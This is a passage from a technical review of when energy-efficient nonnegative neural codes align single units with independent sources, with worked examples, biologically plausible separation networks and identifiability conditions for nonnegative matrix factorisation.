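The result still holds if the readout can add an offset. The readout then depends only on how far the responses lie from their average. For a given energy, nonnegative responses are most spread out when no two of them share an active unit, so the same codes are best. The minimum energy drops to (k − 1)d²/K.

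Whittington and colleagues suggest that this could help explain "grandmother cells", neurons that respond only to a particular person or concept. The theorem requires a separate unit only for the categories that some readout has to distinguish, not for every concept a brain might form. In their simulation, an autoencoder with ten hidden units learned six category vectors drawn at random. Its units separated the categories when the network had all the constraints, but also when it instead had a penalty on the sum of absolute activities. Sparsity could therefore also explain the result, which makes the evidence weaker in one respect than the evidence for independent sources. In their other simulations, the same kind of sparsity penalty did not separate continuous sources.

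### Networks that learn the separation

None of these theorems shows how neurons could find the aligned code. Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii (2017) designed a network to find it in *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks*. The network must process each input as it arrives, its output neurons cannot have negative activity, and its learning rule must be local, meaning that each synapse can change only according to the activity of the two neurons it connects.

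The network has two layers. The first whitens the input without removing the mean, using linear neurons and a set of interneurons that inhibit them. The second performs nonnegative similarity matching. Let H hold the whitened inputs at all time points, one per column, and let Y hold the outputs. The layer looks for the nonnegative Y that minimizes

‖HᵀH − YᵀY‖²,

where HᵀH contains the dot products between every pair of inputs and YᵀY the dot products between the corresponding outputs. Inputs that are alike should therefore produce outputs that are alike. These dot products are exactly what rotation leaves unchanged, so without the nonnegativity constraint every rotation of a solution would be an equally good solution.

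In the second layer, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts inhibition from the other output neurons and sets any negative result to zero. The input connections learn by a Hebbian rule, so each one strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together. Inhibition between two output neurons also strengthens when they are active together, which pushes them toward different sources. Pehlevan and colleagues showed that weights which recover the sources exactly are a stationary point of these rules. In simulation, the learned weights matched the predicted ones almost perfectly.

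Their derivation assumes only that the sources are uncorrelated, which is weaker than independence. Whitening then guarantees that HᵀH equals SᵀS, the dot products of the sources, so the true sources reduce the mismatch to zero. Other outputs may do so too, and Pehlevan and colleagues note that it is hard to show the solution is unique, because checking the known conditions for this kind of matrix factorisation is usually computationally intractable. One necessary condition is that every source is zero at least once.

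That condition is not enough. Suppose both sources are zero a quarter of the time, and otherwise one equals 3 and the other 1, with each source equally likely to be the larger. Each source averages 1.5 and their product averages 2.25, so they are uncorrelated. But neither is ever zero while the other is active, so any rotation of up to 18 degrees keeps both outputs nonnegative. All of these rotations would get a perfect score under similarity matching. To rule them out, one source must sometimes be large while the others are near zero, which independence guarantees.

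Pehlevan and colleagues tested the network on mixtures of 3, 5, 7 and 10 independent sources, with 100,000 samples in each run. Each source was zero half the time and otherwise drawn uniformly from 0 to 3.10. The network did as well as or better than nonnegative principal component analysis, an earlier network with local rules, and online versions of two standard ICA algorithms, FastICA and Infomax. Its advantage grew with the number of sources. It even outperformed FastICA and nonnegative principal component analysis when those algorithms received data whitened in advance, while the network had to learn the whitening itself.

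These sources suit the method well, because a wrong rotation makes an output negative in at least a quarter of samples. The researchers also tuned every algorithm's learning rate to minimize the error against the true sources, which an animal could not do. The comparison between algorithms is fair, but the results may overstate how well any of them would perform on unfamiliar data.

The network also separated two uniformly distributed sources from three exponential ones, and it recovered three exponential sources from a mixture with two weak noise signals. Its first layer removed the noise by reducing five channels to three. Another test mixed four photographs of natural scenes, each 63 by 63 pixels, and the network received the 3,969 mixed pixels 5,000 times in random order. It recovered the images much better than FastICA or nonnegative principal component analysis did. About ten updates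 of each neuron's activity per input were enough. At 10 milliseconds per update, this takes about 100 milliseconds, well below the roughly half second over which natural scenes stay similar.

*Biologically plausible single-layer networks for nonnegative independent component analysis* (Lipshutz, Pehlevan and Chklovskii, 2022) presents two networks that save neurons by combining whitening and rotation in one layer. One keeps the interneurons and adds the nonnegativity constraint to the whitening step. It needs two-thirds as many neurons as the two-layer design, while the other network needs a third as many as that design. The second network's output neurons have two compartments, one that sums the inputs and one that produces the nonnegative output, and the learning rule for the input synapses uses the signals in both.

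The two single-layer networks separate sources less accurately than the two-layer network or nonnegative principal component analysis. Lipshutz and colleagues compared the methods on mixtures of 3 and 10 sources of the same sparse kind and on three photographs of 252 by 252 pixels. Nonnegative principal component analysis received whitened data, however, and its network version does not use local rules. Neither single-layer network has been proven to converge.

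All of these networks depend on whitening and on sources that reach zero, and none minimizes activity energy. They show that local learning can find an aligned code when nonnegativity singles one out, but not that a population of neurons would reach the same code by saving energy.

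## Which joint distributions of sources keep units aligned

Sources don't have to be independent for the optimal code to be aligned. Many dependent sources also reach their extremes together, so mixing them in one unit uses more energy than coding them separately. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues worked out exactly which datasets make the optimal code aligned.

### Removing one corner

Suppose two sources are each −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. A unit that carries s₁ + s₂ needs a bias of 2 to stay nonnegative, because both sources are sometimes −1 at once. Its activity is 0, 2, 2 and 4 across the four combinations, so its energy is 6. Splitting it into two aligned units, s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, reduces the total energy to 4, because each unit is 0 half the time and 2 half the time.

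If the combination (−1, −1) never occurs and the other three are equally likely, the sum s₁ + s₂ never falls below zero, so the mixed unit needs no bias. Its activity is 2 at one data point and 0 at the other two, which gives an energy of 4/3. The best aligned units are now 1 − s₁ and 1 − s₂, because each is silent when its source is high, which is two-thirds of the time. Each uses 4/3, for a total of 8/3, twice the energy of the mixed unit.

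The missing corner saves energy through both the units' means and the sources' covariance. All three units have a mean activity of 2/3, so the squared means add 4/9 to the energy for the mixed unit and 8/9 for the aligned pair, a saving of 4/9. The remaining saving of 8/9 comes from covariance. Without the corner, one source tends to be high when the other is low, so their sum varies less than it would if they were uncorrelated.

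A code can add a mixed unit and weaken the aligned ones, but it cannot consist of a single mixed unit, because no readout could recover two sources from it. Suppose three units have activities a(1 − s₁), a(1 − s₂) and b(s₁ + s₂), with a² + b² = 1 so that each source keeps the same encoding strength. The energy is then 8/3 − (4/3)b², and the squared readout weights sum to 2/(1 − b⁴). At b² = 0.1, the energy is 5 per cent lower than the aligned code's and the readout weights are only 1 per cent higher. For codes of this form, the total loss is lowest at b² ≈ 0.27, where it is about 3 per cent below the aligned code's. Each unit is active at exactly one data point, so the code represents the remaining corners much like three categories.

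### The exact condition

The theorem extends this comparison to any finite dataset. Subtract each source's mean, and write s̄ⱼ for the result. If a source reaches further below its mean than above it, reverse its sign. Let mⱼ be the distance from the mean of source j down to its lowest value, and let cⱼₖ be the covariance of sources j and k. The optimal code is aligned if and only if

(min w·s̄)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖcⱼₖ > Σⱼ wⱼ²mⱼ²

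for every set of weights w with at least two nonzero entries, where the minimum runs over the data points.

The inequality compares a mixed unit with the aligned units that could replace it. The term (min w·s̄)² is the square of the mixed unit's mean activity, which is the bias it needs once the sources have mean zero. The covariance term is how much correlations raise or lower the mixed unit's variance. The right side is the sum of the squared biases of aligned units with the same weights. The variances of the individual sources would appear on both sides, so they cancel. For the unit s₁ + s₂ in the three-corner example, the left side is 4/9 − 8/9 = −4/9 and the right side is 8/9. The inequality fails by 4/3, which is the energy the mixed unit saves.

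The condition is sufficient. If every inequality holds, replacing every mixed unit with aligned units of the same weights lowers the activity energy. The replacement also leaves each source's encoding strength unchanged, so by the earlier argument for aligned codes it cannot raise the weight cost.

If the inequality is reversed for some w, the method of the last example improves an aligned code. It adds a faint unit with weights εw and weakens the aligned units just enough to keep the encoding strengths the same. The energy falls in proportion to ε², while the readout weights rise only in proportion to ε⁴, so a small enough ε always lowers the total. This works for any positive penalty λ, which is why λ does not appear in the condition. The theorem assumes more units than sources because the faint mixture needs a unit of its own.

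### An ellipse inside the data

There are infinitely many sets of weights to check, but Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues showed that a single geometric test can cover them all. For two sources, define the matrix

F = [ m₁², −c₁₂ ; −c₁₂, m₂² ],

where the semicolon separates the rows. With more sources, F has the squared minima on its diagonal and the negative covariances everywhere else. The inequality then becomes (min w·s̄)² > wᵀFw.

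When w has length 1, the left side is the squared distance that the data extend from their mean in the direction opposite to w. The right side is the squared distance that the ellipse yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 extends in that direction. One convex shape contains another exactly when it extends at least as far in every direction. Apart from ties, the optimal code is therefore aligned if the convex hull of the data encloses the ellipse, and mixed otherwise. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

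The diagonal of F sets the size of the ellipse, which always just reaches the lowest value of each source. The covariances tilt it. If two sources are positively correlated, the ellipse leans toward the corners where one is high and the other low. Those corners contain the fewest data points, but the hull has to extend far enough into them to contain the ellipse.

If the sources are uncorrelated and range from −1 to 1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. A square of data contains this circle with room to spare at the corners, so the corners don't have to be complete. Suppose we slice equal triangles off all four. By symmetry, the means and the covariance stay at zero, so the circle doesn't change. The variance is the same for the aligned code and for the code rotated by 45 degrees, and only the biases differ:

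| Share of the square removed | Sum of squared biases, aligned code | Sum of squared biases, 45° code |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 4.5% | 2.00 | 2.89 |
| 17% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 32% | 2.00 | 1.44 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

When the cuts remove 17 per cent of the square's area, it becomes a regular octagon whose eight sides all touch the circle, and the two codes use the same energy. With larger cuts, the mixed code uses less. At 50 per cent the data fill a diamond, and the units that use the least energy encode s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂. If the data are spread evenly over the diamond, these two combinations are independent, so one could equally regard them as the real sources.

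The test is stricter for finite samples than these smooth shapes suggest. The ellipse touches the line of lowest s̄₁ at s̄₂ = c₁₂/m₁, and the hull must contain that point. So the lowest value of the first source must occur either with a second-source value of exactly c₁₂/m₁ or with values on both sides of it. In a random sample from a continuous distribution, only one data point has the lowest value, so the exact condition almost always fails and the best code is slightly tilted. With 10,000 points spread evenly over a square, the tilt is a small fraction of a degree. The exact condition is easiest to meet when sources take a limited set of values, as in the corner example.

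### Why range-independent sources pass

Sources whose extremes occur in every combination always meet the condition. A mixed unit's bias is then the sum of the corresponding aligned units' biases, so its activity at every data point is the sum of their activities. Because these activities are never negative, the square of their sum is at least the sum of their squares. The square of the sum is strictly larger whenever two of the activities are positive at once, which must happen at some corner.

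This argument doesn't depend on how often each combination occurs, so units can stay aligned even when the sources are strongly correlated. Suppose two sources each take the value −1 or 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. They agree 95 per cent of the time and differ in each of the two possible ways 2.5 per cent of the time. The lowest-energy way to mix them equally is s₁ − s₂ + 2, which is usually 2 but occasionally 0 or 4. Its energy is 4.2, compared with 4 for the aligned pair. At a correlation of 0.99, the mixture's energy is 4.02. The advantage of alignment shrinks as the correlation grows, but it disappears only when the sources never differ.

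With three or more sources, making every pair range-independent does not guarantee alignment. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues state their corollary with a condition on pairs, which requires each source's lowest value to occur alongside both extremes of every other source. They paraphrase this as requiring data at all the extreme corners. The two statements agree for two sources but not for three, where only the second guarantees alignment.

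The optimal code can be mixed even when every pair of sources is independent. Suppose three sources of −1 or 1 occur in just four equally likely combinations: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Any two of the sources are independent, and all four of their joint values occur. But the three sources are never all −1, so their sum never falls below −1. A unit that carries s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + 1 has an activity of 4 at (1, 1, 1) and is silent at the other three combinations, so its energy is 4. Three aligned units with the same weights have a total energy of 6, so the optimal code is mixed.

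When F has a negative eigenvalue, the equation in the ellipse test describes an unbounded surface instead of an ellipse. The paper concludes that the optimal code must be mixed in that case, but this contradicts the argument for range-independent sources. Suppose three sources of −1 or 1 are all high 44 per cent of the time and all low 44 per cent of the time, and each of the other six combinations has a probability of 2 per cent. Every covariance is 0.84, which gives F a negative eigenvalue, but the optimal code is aligned because all eight corners occur. The inequality remains a reliable test when the ellipse does not exist. It holds automatically in the directions where wᵀFw is negative, because a square cannot be less than a negative number.

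Uncorrelated sources do not guarantee aligned units. The signals cos t and cos 2t are uncorrelated over a full cycle, and each ranges from −1 to 1. But cos 2t is 1 whenever cos t is −1, so they never reach their minima together. Their sum falls only to −1.125, and a unit that carries it has an activity energy of about 2.27, compared with 3 for the aligned pair. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues proved that mixing two oscillations saves activity energy whenever one frequency is a whole-number multiple of the other. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the oscillations come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and alignment is best.

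### Round distributions

If two sources are spread evenly over a disc of radius R, they are uncorrelated and each has a minimum of −R. The matrix F is R² times the identity, so the ellipse is the edge of the disc, which is also the edge of the hull. A unit whose weights have length 1 therefore needs a bias of R to stay nonnegative, whichever way the weights point. For R = 1, a two-unit code uses 2.5 units of energy at every rotation, so nonnegativity and the energy penalty don't favor aligning the units with the sources.

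Dorrell, Latham and Whittington add a second requirement for such ties. The hull must enclose the ellipse and may touch it only where the ellipse extends furthest along a source's axis. The disc touches the ellipse everywhere, and the regular octagon touches it at four additional points, so in both cases mixed codes are as good as aligned ones.

Gaussian sources raise a similar problem because their range has no limit. No finite bias keeps a unit's activity nonnegative, so the theorem for independent sources does not cover them. Suppose we relax the constraint and set every unit's bias to three standard deviations of its activity, which lets it fall below zero about once in 740 samples. If the sources are independent with variance 1, a unit whose weights have length r has variance r² and bias 3r, so its energy is 10r². The total energy is ten times the sum of the squared weights, which rotation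 does not change.

This parallels the Gaussian exception in independent component analysis. By a classical result, Gaussians are the only independent sources whose joint distribution is the same after every rotation. Independent component analysis can use the whole distribution, but the energy comparison depends only on the outline of the data and the covariances. If uncorrelated data have a circular outline, all rotations therefore require the same energy, however the data are distributed inside the circle.

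A small change to the distribution's outline can determine whether an aligned code uses less energy than a rotated one. Suppose two independent Gaussian sources have variance 1, and we discard every sample more than 3 units from the origin. The outline is a circle, and a two-unit code uses about 19.9 units of energy at every angle. If we instead discard a sample only when either source is below −3 or above 3, the outline is a square. The aligned code still uses about 19.9, but the code rotated by 45 degrees uses 37.9. The two datasets differ only by the samples in the corners of the square, about 0.6 per cent of the data.

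This sensitivity comes from requiring exact reconstruction and nonnegative activity at every data point, however rare. A network that is allowed small errors doesn't have to fit the rarest points.

### Tests on linear codes

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues checked the condition by finding optimal linear codes numerically. In one test, they built a dataset whose convex hull just enclosed the ellipse, and every unit in the optimal code was aligned. They then removed one data point, which left part of the ellipse outside the hull, and the optimal code became mixed.

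They also generated many datasets and measured the angle between the weights of each code's most mixed unit and the nearest source axis. The condition correctly predicted which codes had an angle of zero. Datasets that violated the inequalities by more tended to produce more strongly mixed units. The theorem does not predict this trend, because it only determines whether the optimal code is mixed.

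On the same datasets, alignment was not predicted by multi-information, which measures how far the sources' joint distribution is from the one they would have if they were independent. In the examples above, the two sources with a correlation of 0.9 share about 0.71 bits of information and their optimal code is aligned, while the sources in the three-corner example share only 0.25 bits and their optimal code is mixed. Multi-information fails because it increases whether data are missing from the middle or from a corner, but only a missing corner reduces the bias that a mixed unit needs.

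These tests use the same linear setting as the theorem, so their agreement with it mainly confirms the mathematics. Nonlinear networks are a harder test, and there too, removing data from the corners of the sources' joint distribution causes more mixing than other changes that make the sources equally dependent.

### Sources with several dimensions

The exact condition applies to sources that are single numbers and reach the population unmixed. If the population receives mixtures, the ellipse also depends on the mixing matrix and λ. Many real-world variables take more than one number to describe. For example, a direction on a circle takes a sine and a cosine, and a location in a room takes two coordinates.

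For sources with several coordinates, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues give only a sufficient condition. Suppose a unit's activity is a weighted sum of the coordinates of a location x, plus a weighted sum of the coordinates of a direction y, plus a bias. Each weighted sum is a single number, so the earlier argument applies to the two sums. If every location can occur with every direction, the sums reach their minima together, and splitting the unit into one for location and one for direction saves energy. Encoding location and direction in separate populations also makes their encodings perpendicular, which keeps the readout weights small.

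The result implies that separate populations encode the two sources, but it does not determine how each population divides up the coordinates of its source. The sine and cosine of a direction, for example, lie on a circle, so they cannot both be at their minimums at once, and a single unit may well combine them.

A necessary condition is harder to find for sources with several dimensions. The proof for one-dimensional sources works by checking whether slightly mixing the sources improves the best aligned code. That code is easy to write down, since each source gets one unit that carries a scaled and shifted copy of it. For a source with several dimensions, finding the best code for that source alone may be as hard as solving the whole problem. The theory therefore guarantees separate populations when location and direction occur in every combination, but it does not determine exactly how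 many combinations can be missing before mixing uses less energy.

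## Nonnegative matrix factorisation and inputs that mix the sources

A neural population usually receives mixtures of sources, and two sources may change its input in similar ways. Engineers and statisticians faced a closely related problem when they tried to split nonnegative data, such as images, into parts. The conditions they found for a unique split have the same geometric form as the ellipse test. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington later extended the ellipse test to mixing matrices whose columns overlap.

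### Two kinds of factorisation

Let X hold the data, with one column per data point, and let S hold the corresponding source values. Nonnegative matrix factorisation is the problem of finding a mixing matrix A and sources S, both with no negative entries, such that X = AS. In the semi-nonnegative version, only S has to be nonnegative, so a source can lower some channels of the data while raising others. A neural population with nonnegative activity and readout weights of either sign fits the semi-nonnegative version.

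Both versions start with the ambiguity of blind source separation, which is not limited to rotations. For any invertible matrix B, BS and AB⁻¹ fit the data as well as S and A. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) calls a factorisation identifiable if every solution equals the true factors apart from the order and scale of the sources.

Requiring S to be nonnegative is not enough. We can always replace s₂ with s₁ + s₂, which is still nonnegative, and subtract the second column of A from the first. The data stay the same, because

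(A₁ − A₂)s₁ + A₂(s₁ + s₂) = A₁s₁ + A₂s₂.

If A must be nonnegative too, this step may be impossible. Suppose one channel responds to s₂ but not to s₁. Subtracting any amount of A₂ from A₁ then makes that channel's weight negative. The fully nonnegative problem can therefore have a unique solution on its own, while the semi-nonnegative problem needs a further condition, such as Plumbley's assumption that the sources are independent or a penalty on activity and weights.

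### Parts of faces

In 1999, Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung applied nonnegative matrix factorisation to photographs of faces. The columns of A, viewed as images, resembled parts of a face, such as noses and mouths. Principal component analysis and vector quantisation produced images of whole faces from the same kind of data. Components that can only be added cannot cancel one another, so a component containing one person's whole face is of little use for building another's. Lee and Seung reported that nonnegativity mattered more to this result than the exact measure of reconstruction error.

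But components that only add are not always the true parts. For example, a set of drawings might show a figure whose body is always present and whose arm is either up or down. The natural parts are the body, the raised arm and the lowered arm. If we halve the brightness of the body and add the missing half to both arm images, nothing becomes negative, and every drawing stays the same because it contains exactly one of the two arms. Each "arm" now includes a faint copy of the body. Any other fraction would fit the data equally well.

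*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) treats the question geometrically. Every data point is a sum of the columns of A with nonnegative weights, so it lies inside the cone that has those columns as its edges. Since A is nonnegative, this cone lies inside the positive orthant, the region where no coordinate is negative. Factorising the data means finding a cone that contains the data, stays inside the orthant, and has one edge per source. If there is enough space between the data and the boundary of the orthant, the cone can tilt and still fit, and each tilted cone gives another factorisation.

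Donoho and Stodden proved that only one cone fits if some of the data are spread across the orthant's faces in a suitable way. Their examples are synthetic images of objects with movable parts. Each part in each position lights some pixel that nothing else lights (separated support), and the parts' positions occur in every combination (factorial sampling). Factorial sampling is close to the requirement that range-independent sources reach their extremes in every combination.

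Later work calls the strongest version of such conditions separability. The sources are separable if each one is active alone at some data point, and the mixing matrix is separable if each source has a channel that responds only to it. Separability makes the solution unique and easier to compute, but *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that most datasets do not satisfy it for both factors.

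### Data that surround a cone

Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami found a weaker condition, which the review *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) describes as a significant departure from separability. They called it sufficient scattering. For k sources, it involves the round cone

C = {x : x₁ + … + xₖ ≥ √(k − 1) ‖x‖},

which fits inside the positive orthant and touches each of its faces. The first part of the condition is that the cone spanned by the data points' source values contains C. The second part is that no orthogonal matrix keeps all the source values nonnegative, apart from those that reorder the sources. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) calls the second part a mild condition that usually holds when the first does.

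When there are three sources, we can rescale each data point so that its source values sum to 1. The points then lie in a triangle, with only one source active at each corner. Separability requires a data point at every corner, while sufficient scattering requires only that the convex hull of the points contains the triangle's inscribed circle.

Suppose each input lacks one of the three sources and contains the other two in the ratio 3 to 1, and all six possible arrangements occur. No source is ever active alone, so the data are not separable. The largest source makes up 75 per cent of each input, while no source exceeds 67 per cent anywhere on the inscribed circle, so the hull of the data still contains the circle.

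Proportions of 2 to 1 are not enough, because the hull then touches the circle at three extra points and the second part of the condition fails. Suppose the source values at each data point, and the weights in each row of A, are 2, 1 and 0 in some order. Replacing every source value s with 2 − s and every weight a with 2 − a changes each entry of AS by 12 − 6 − 6 = 0, so the data are unchanged. Both new factors are nonnegative, but each new source is high exactly when the old one was low, so it isn't a rescaled copy of any true source. With proportions of 3 to 1, the corresponding replacement would turn a 3 into −1/3.

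Sufficient scattering becomes a much weaker condition than separability as the number of sources grows. The round region fills 60 per cent of the triangle for three sources, 13 per cent of the corresponding shape for five, and about 0.06 per cent for ten. With two sources, C is the whole quadrant and the two conditions are the same.

The factorisation is unique up to order and scale if X has rank k and both the sources and the rows of A are sufficiently scattered. The proof of this theorem compares the true factors with any other pair, BS and AB⁻¹. The rows of B are b₁ to bₖ, and the columns of B⁻¹ are c₁ to cₖ.

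1. Since BS is nonnegative, each bᵢ has a nonnegative dot product with every data point's source values, and so with everything in C. This is possible only if the entries of bᵢ sum to at least its length. The scattering of A implies the same for each cᵢ.
2. The determinant of a matrix is at most the product of its rows' lengths, or of its columns' lengths. The determinants of B and B⁻¹ multiply to 1. If pᵢ is the sum of the entries of bᵢ times the sum of the entries of cᵢ, the product of all the pᵢ is therefore at least 1.
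3. Because B⁻¹B is the identity, the pᵢ add up to k. The product of k positive numbers that add up to k is at most 1, so every inequality so far must be an equality. In particular, the rows of B are perpendicular. After rescaling its rows, B is an orthogonal matrix that keeps the sources nonnegative, and by the second part of the condition it can only reorder them.

In practice, the condition on A is harder to meet. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) observes that the sources are often sparse enough to be sufficiently scattered, but that A often is not, for example in recommender systems and in hyperspectral imaging, which records many wavelengths at each pixel. Researchers therefore add penalties that favor sparse factors or a small volume enclosed by the columns of A.

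The condition is also hard to verify. Scattering fails if some vector has entries that sum to 1, a nonnegative dot product with every data point's source values, and a length greater than 1. Ruling this out requires finding the longest vector in a region bounded by flat faces. That vector is at a corner, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of sources. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* (Gillis and Luce, 2024) showed that an optimization program can still check realistic datasets in a reasonable time if there are not too many sources.

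A dataset can also come close to failing the sufficiently scattered condition, which matters when the data are noisy. For three or more sources, *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) shows that sufficiently scattered data always enclose the part of a slightly wider cone than C that lies within the orthant. How much wider this cone can be is a measure of how far the data are from failing.

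### The autoencoder and its ellipse

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington study a network that solves a semi-nonnegative problem, so A can have entries of either sign. The only requirement on A is that its columns are linearly independent. The network receives x = As and has one hidden layer with more units than sources. The hidden activity z = Wᵢₙx + bᵢₙ must be nonnegative, and the readout Wₒᵤₜz + bₒᵤₜ must equal x exactly. The loss is the activity energy plus λ times the sum of the squared entries of both weight matrices.

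The matrix G = AᵀA describes the geometry of A through the dot products between A's columns. If the columns have length 1, the off-diagonal entries of G are the cosines of the angles between columns.

Consider first the best aligned code. One unit encodes source j with strength dⱼ, so its activity is dⱼ(s̄ⱼ + mⱼ). As before, s̄ⱼ is the source minus its mean, mⱼ is the distance from the mean down to the lowest value, and cⱼₖ is a covariance. Write vⱼ for the variance. The code's total cost is

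Σⱼ [dⱼ²(vⱼ + mⱼ² + λ(G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ) + λGⱼⱼ/dⱼ²].

The first two terms in the inner bracket are the activity energy. The third is the input weights, which have to be large if the source is hard to tell apart from the others in the data. The last term is the readout weights. The cost is lowest when

dⱼ⁴ = λGⱼⱼ/(vⱼ + mⱼ² + λ(G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ).

Now add a very faint unit with weights εw. It uses some activity and some input weights, but it also makes the readout easier, so the readout weights can shrink. Adding up the changes gives ε² times

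(min w·s̄)² − wᵀFw, where Fⱼₖ = λGⱼₖ/(dⱼ²dₖ²) − λ(G⁻¹)ⱼₖ − cⱼₖ.

This is the earlier inequality with a new matrix F. The diagonal entries are still mⱼ², because the formula for dⱼ makes everything else cancel. If the columns of A are perpendicular, G and its inverse are diagonal, so the off-diagonal entries of F are −cⱼₖ and we recover the earlier ellipse test. Otherwise, the overlaps between the columns tilt the ellipse, as correlations between the sources do.

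Dorrell, Latham and Whittington call the sources tightly scattered with respect to A if their convex hull contains the ellipse yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 and touches it only where the ellipse extends furthest along a source's axis. They prove that every optimal code is aligned, with each source in at least one unit, if and only if the sources are tightly scattered.

The condition is necessary because, if the ellipse extends outside the hull in some direction, adding a faint unit in that direction lowers the cost. It is sufficient because the problem is convex. We can combine the units of the best aligned code with those of any other code, scaling the aligned units by √(1 − t) and the others by √t. As t goes from 0 to 1, the population changes from the aligned code to the other code, and the dot products between responses change linearly. The total cost is a convex function of these dot products, so if it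 doesn't fall at the start, it never drops below its starting value. Near t = 0, the other code's units are faint additions, and the inequality guarantees that they don't lower the cost. Slightly weakening the aligned units has no first-order effect because their strengths were already optimal.

Earlier conditions for factorisation problems of this kind were either necessary or sufficient, but not both. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington believe theirs is the first necessary and sufficient condition for semi-nonnegative factorisation. The round cone C is the same for every dataset, because any nonnegative factors that fit the data solve the plain nonnegative problem. The autoencoder finds the factors with the lowest penalty, so its ellipse also depends on the covariances, the overlaps in A and the weight penalty.

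Convexity is more useful for the proof than for computation, because an algorithm that used it would have to test whether a matrix of dot products could come from nonnegative responses, and that test is NP-hard.

### Why overlapping columns favor overlapping encodings

Suppose two columns of A have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5. Raising both sources by 1 moves the data by a squared distance of 3, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 moves the data by a squared distance of 1. The sum of the sources therefore has a larger effect on the data than their difference.

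Both the input and readout weights can be smaller if the population encodes the sum more strongly than the difference. The readout has to produce larger changes for the sum, so a strong encoding of the sum lets it use smaller weights. The difference varies little in the data, so encoding it strongly requires large input weights. Two equally strong aligned units encode the sum and the difference equally well. Adding a third unit that carries s₁ + s₂ strengthens only the sum, which makes the encodings of the two sources overlap. If the cosine is negative, the same argument favors a unit that carries s₁ − s₂.

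For an exact calculation, take two sources that are each −1 or 1, with all four corners equally likely. Their variances and squared minima are all 1 and their covariance is zero. Let the columns of A have length 1 and cosine ρ. Then the diagonal entries of F are 1, and the off-diagonal entry is

f = 2ρ + 2λρ/(1 − ρ²).

A mixed unit with weights w₁ and w₂ has a squared bias of (|w₁| + |w₂|)², while wᵀFw is w₁² + w₂² + 2fw₁w₂. The first is larger for every mixture exactly when f is between −1 and 1. As f approaches 1, the ellipse flattens toward the diagonal of the square, and at f = 1 it collapses onto it. The units therefore stay aligned only up to a certain overlap:

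| Weight cost λ | Cosine at which alignment fails | Angle between the columns |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 64° |
| 1 | 0.24 | 76° |
| 10 | 0.05 | 87° |

These sources would stay aligned for any λ if the columns were perpendicular. When the columns overlap, alignment depends on λ, and a strong weight penalty lets even a small overlap cause mixing. Two random columns with 50 channels typically have a cosine of 0.14, which is small enough to avoid mixing at every λ in the table except 10.

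Beyond the threshold, the saving from mixing is small. At ρ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the best aligned code gives each source a strength of 0.74. A cheaper code lowers this to 0.64 and adds a third unit that weights both sources by 0.34:

| Cost | Best aligned code | With a mixed unit |
|---|---|---|
| Activity energy | 2.19 | 2.33 |
| Input weights | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| Readout weights | 3.65 | 3.57 |
| Total | 7.30 | 7.14 |

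The mixed unit raises the activity energy, as the theorem for independent sources predicts, but it lowers the weight energy by more. Most of that reduction is in the input weights.

### Overlap that prevents mixing

Overlap can also have the opposite effect. In the three-corner example, the two sources are never both −1. When the columns of A are perpendicular, the optimal code includes a unit for s₁ + s₂, because the missing corner means that unit needs no bias. If the columns point partly in opposite directions, the weight penalty favors s₁ − s₂ instead, and the two effects can cancel.

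For this dataset, the diagonal entries of F are 4/9 and the off-diagonal entry is

4/9 + (4/3)ρ + 2λρ/(1 − ρ²).

The convex hull is a triangle, and it contains the ellipse only if this entry is below −2/9. With λ = 1 and ρ = −0.25, the entry is −0.42, so the optimal code is aligned. The inequality implies that alignment is optimal when the cosine between the columns is between about −0.37 and −0.20. Above this range, the missing corner has the larger effect and the code mixes the sources as a sum, while below it the weight penalty has the larger effect and the code mixes them as a difference.

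Dorrell, Latham and Whittington checked both effects by numerically optimizing small networks. In one dataset, the units were aligned when the columns were perpendicular and mixed when the columns pointed partly in opposite directions. In another, they were mixed when the columns were perpendicular and aligned when the columns overlapped by a specific amount. Like the earlier tests on linear codes, these simulations mainly confirm the mathematics.

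In both effects, a unit may be mixed because of how the inputs combine the sources. An experimenter who measured only the sources' joint distribution could predict the wrong code, even if they applied the exact condition for perpendicular columns.

### A weak weight cost does not restore alignment

Whittington and colleagues proved their theorem for mixing matrices with perpendicular columns, but conjectured that a small enough weight cost would favor alignment for any mixing matrix. They reasoned that the cross terms in the activity energy always favor aligned units and that only the weight cost can counteract them, so the cross terms should outweigh a weak weight cost.

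In their version of the problem, the readout weights are the only weights penalised, with strength β. The conjecture then fails because codes can be rescaled. As shown earlier, a code with energy E and summed squared readout weights K has a minimum total penalty of 2√(βEK) when it can be rescaled. Reducing β multiplies this minimum by the same factor for every code, so it doesn't change which code is best. However small β is, the weight penalty is still half of the best code's total.

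The corner sources give a counterexample. With no penalty on input weights, the off-diagonal entry of F is 2ρ for every β, so alignment fails at a cosine of 0.5. At a cosine of 0.8, the best aligned code has a penalty of 5.66√β, while a code with an added mixed unit has a penalty of 5.54√β, which is 2 per cent lower however small β is.

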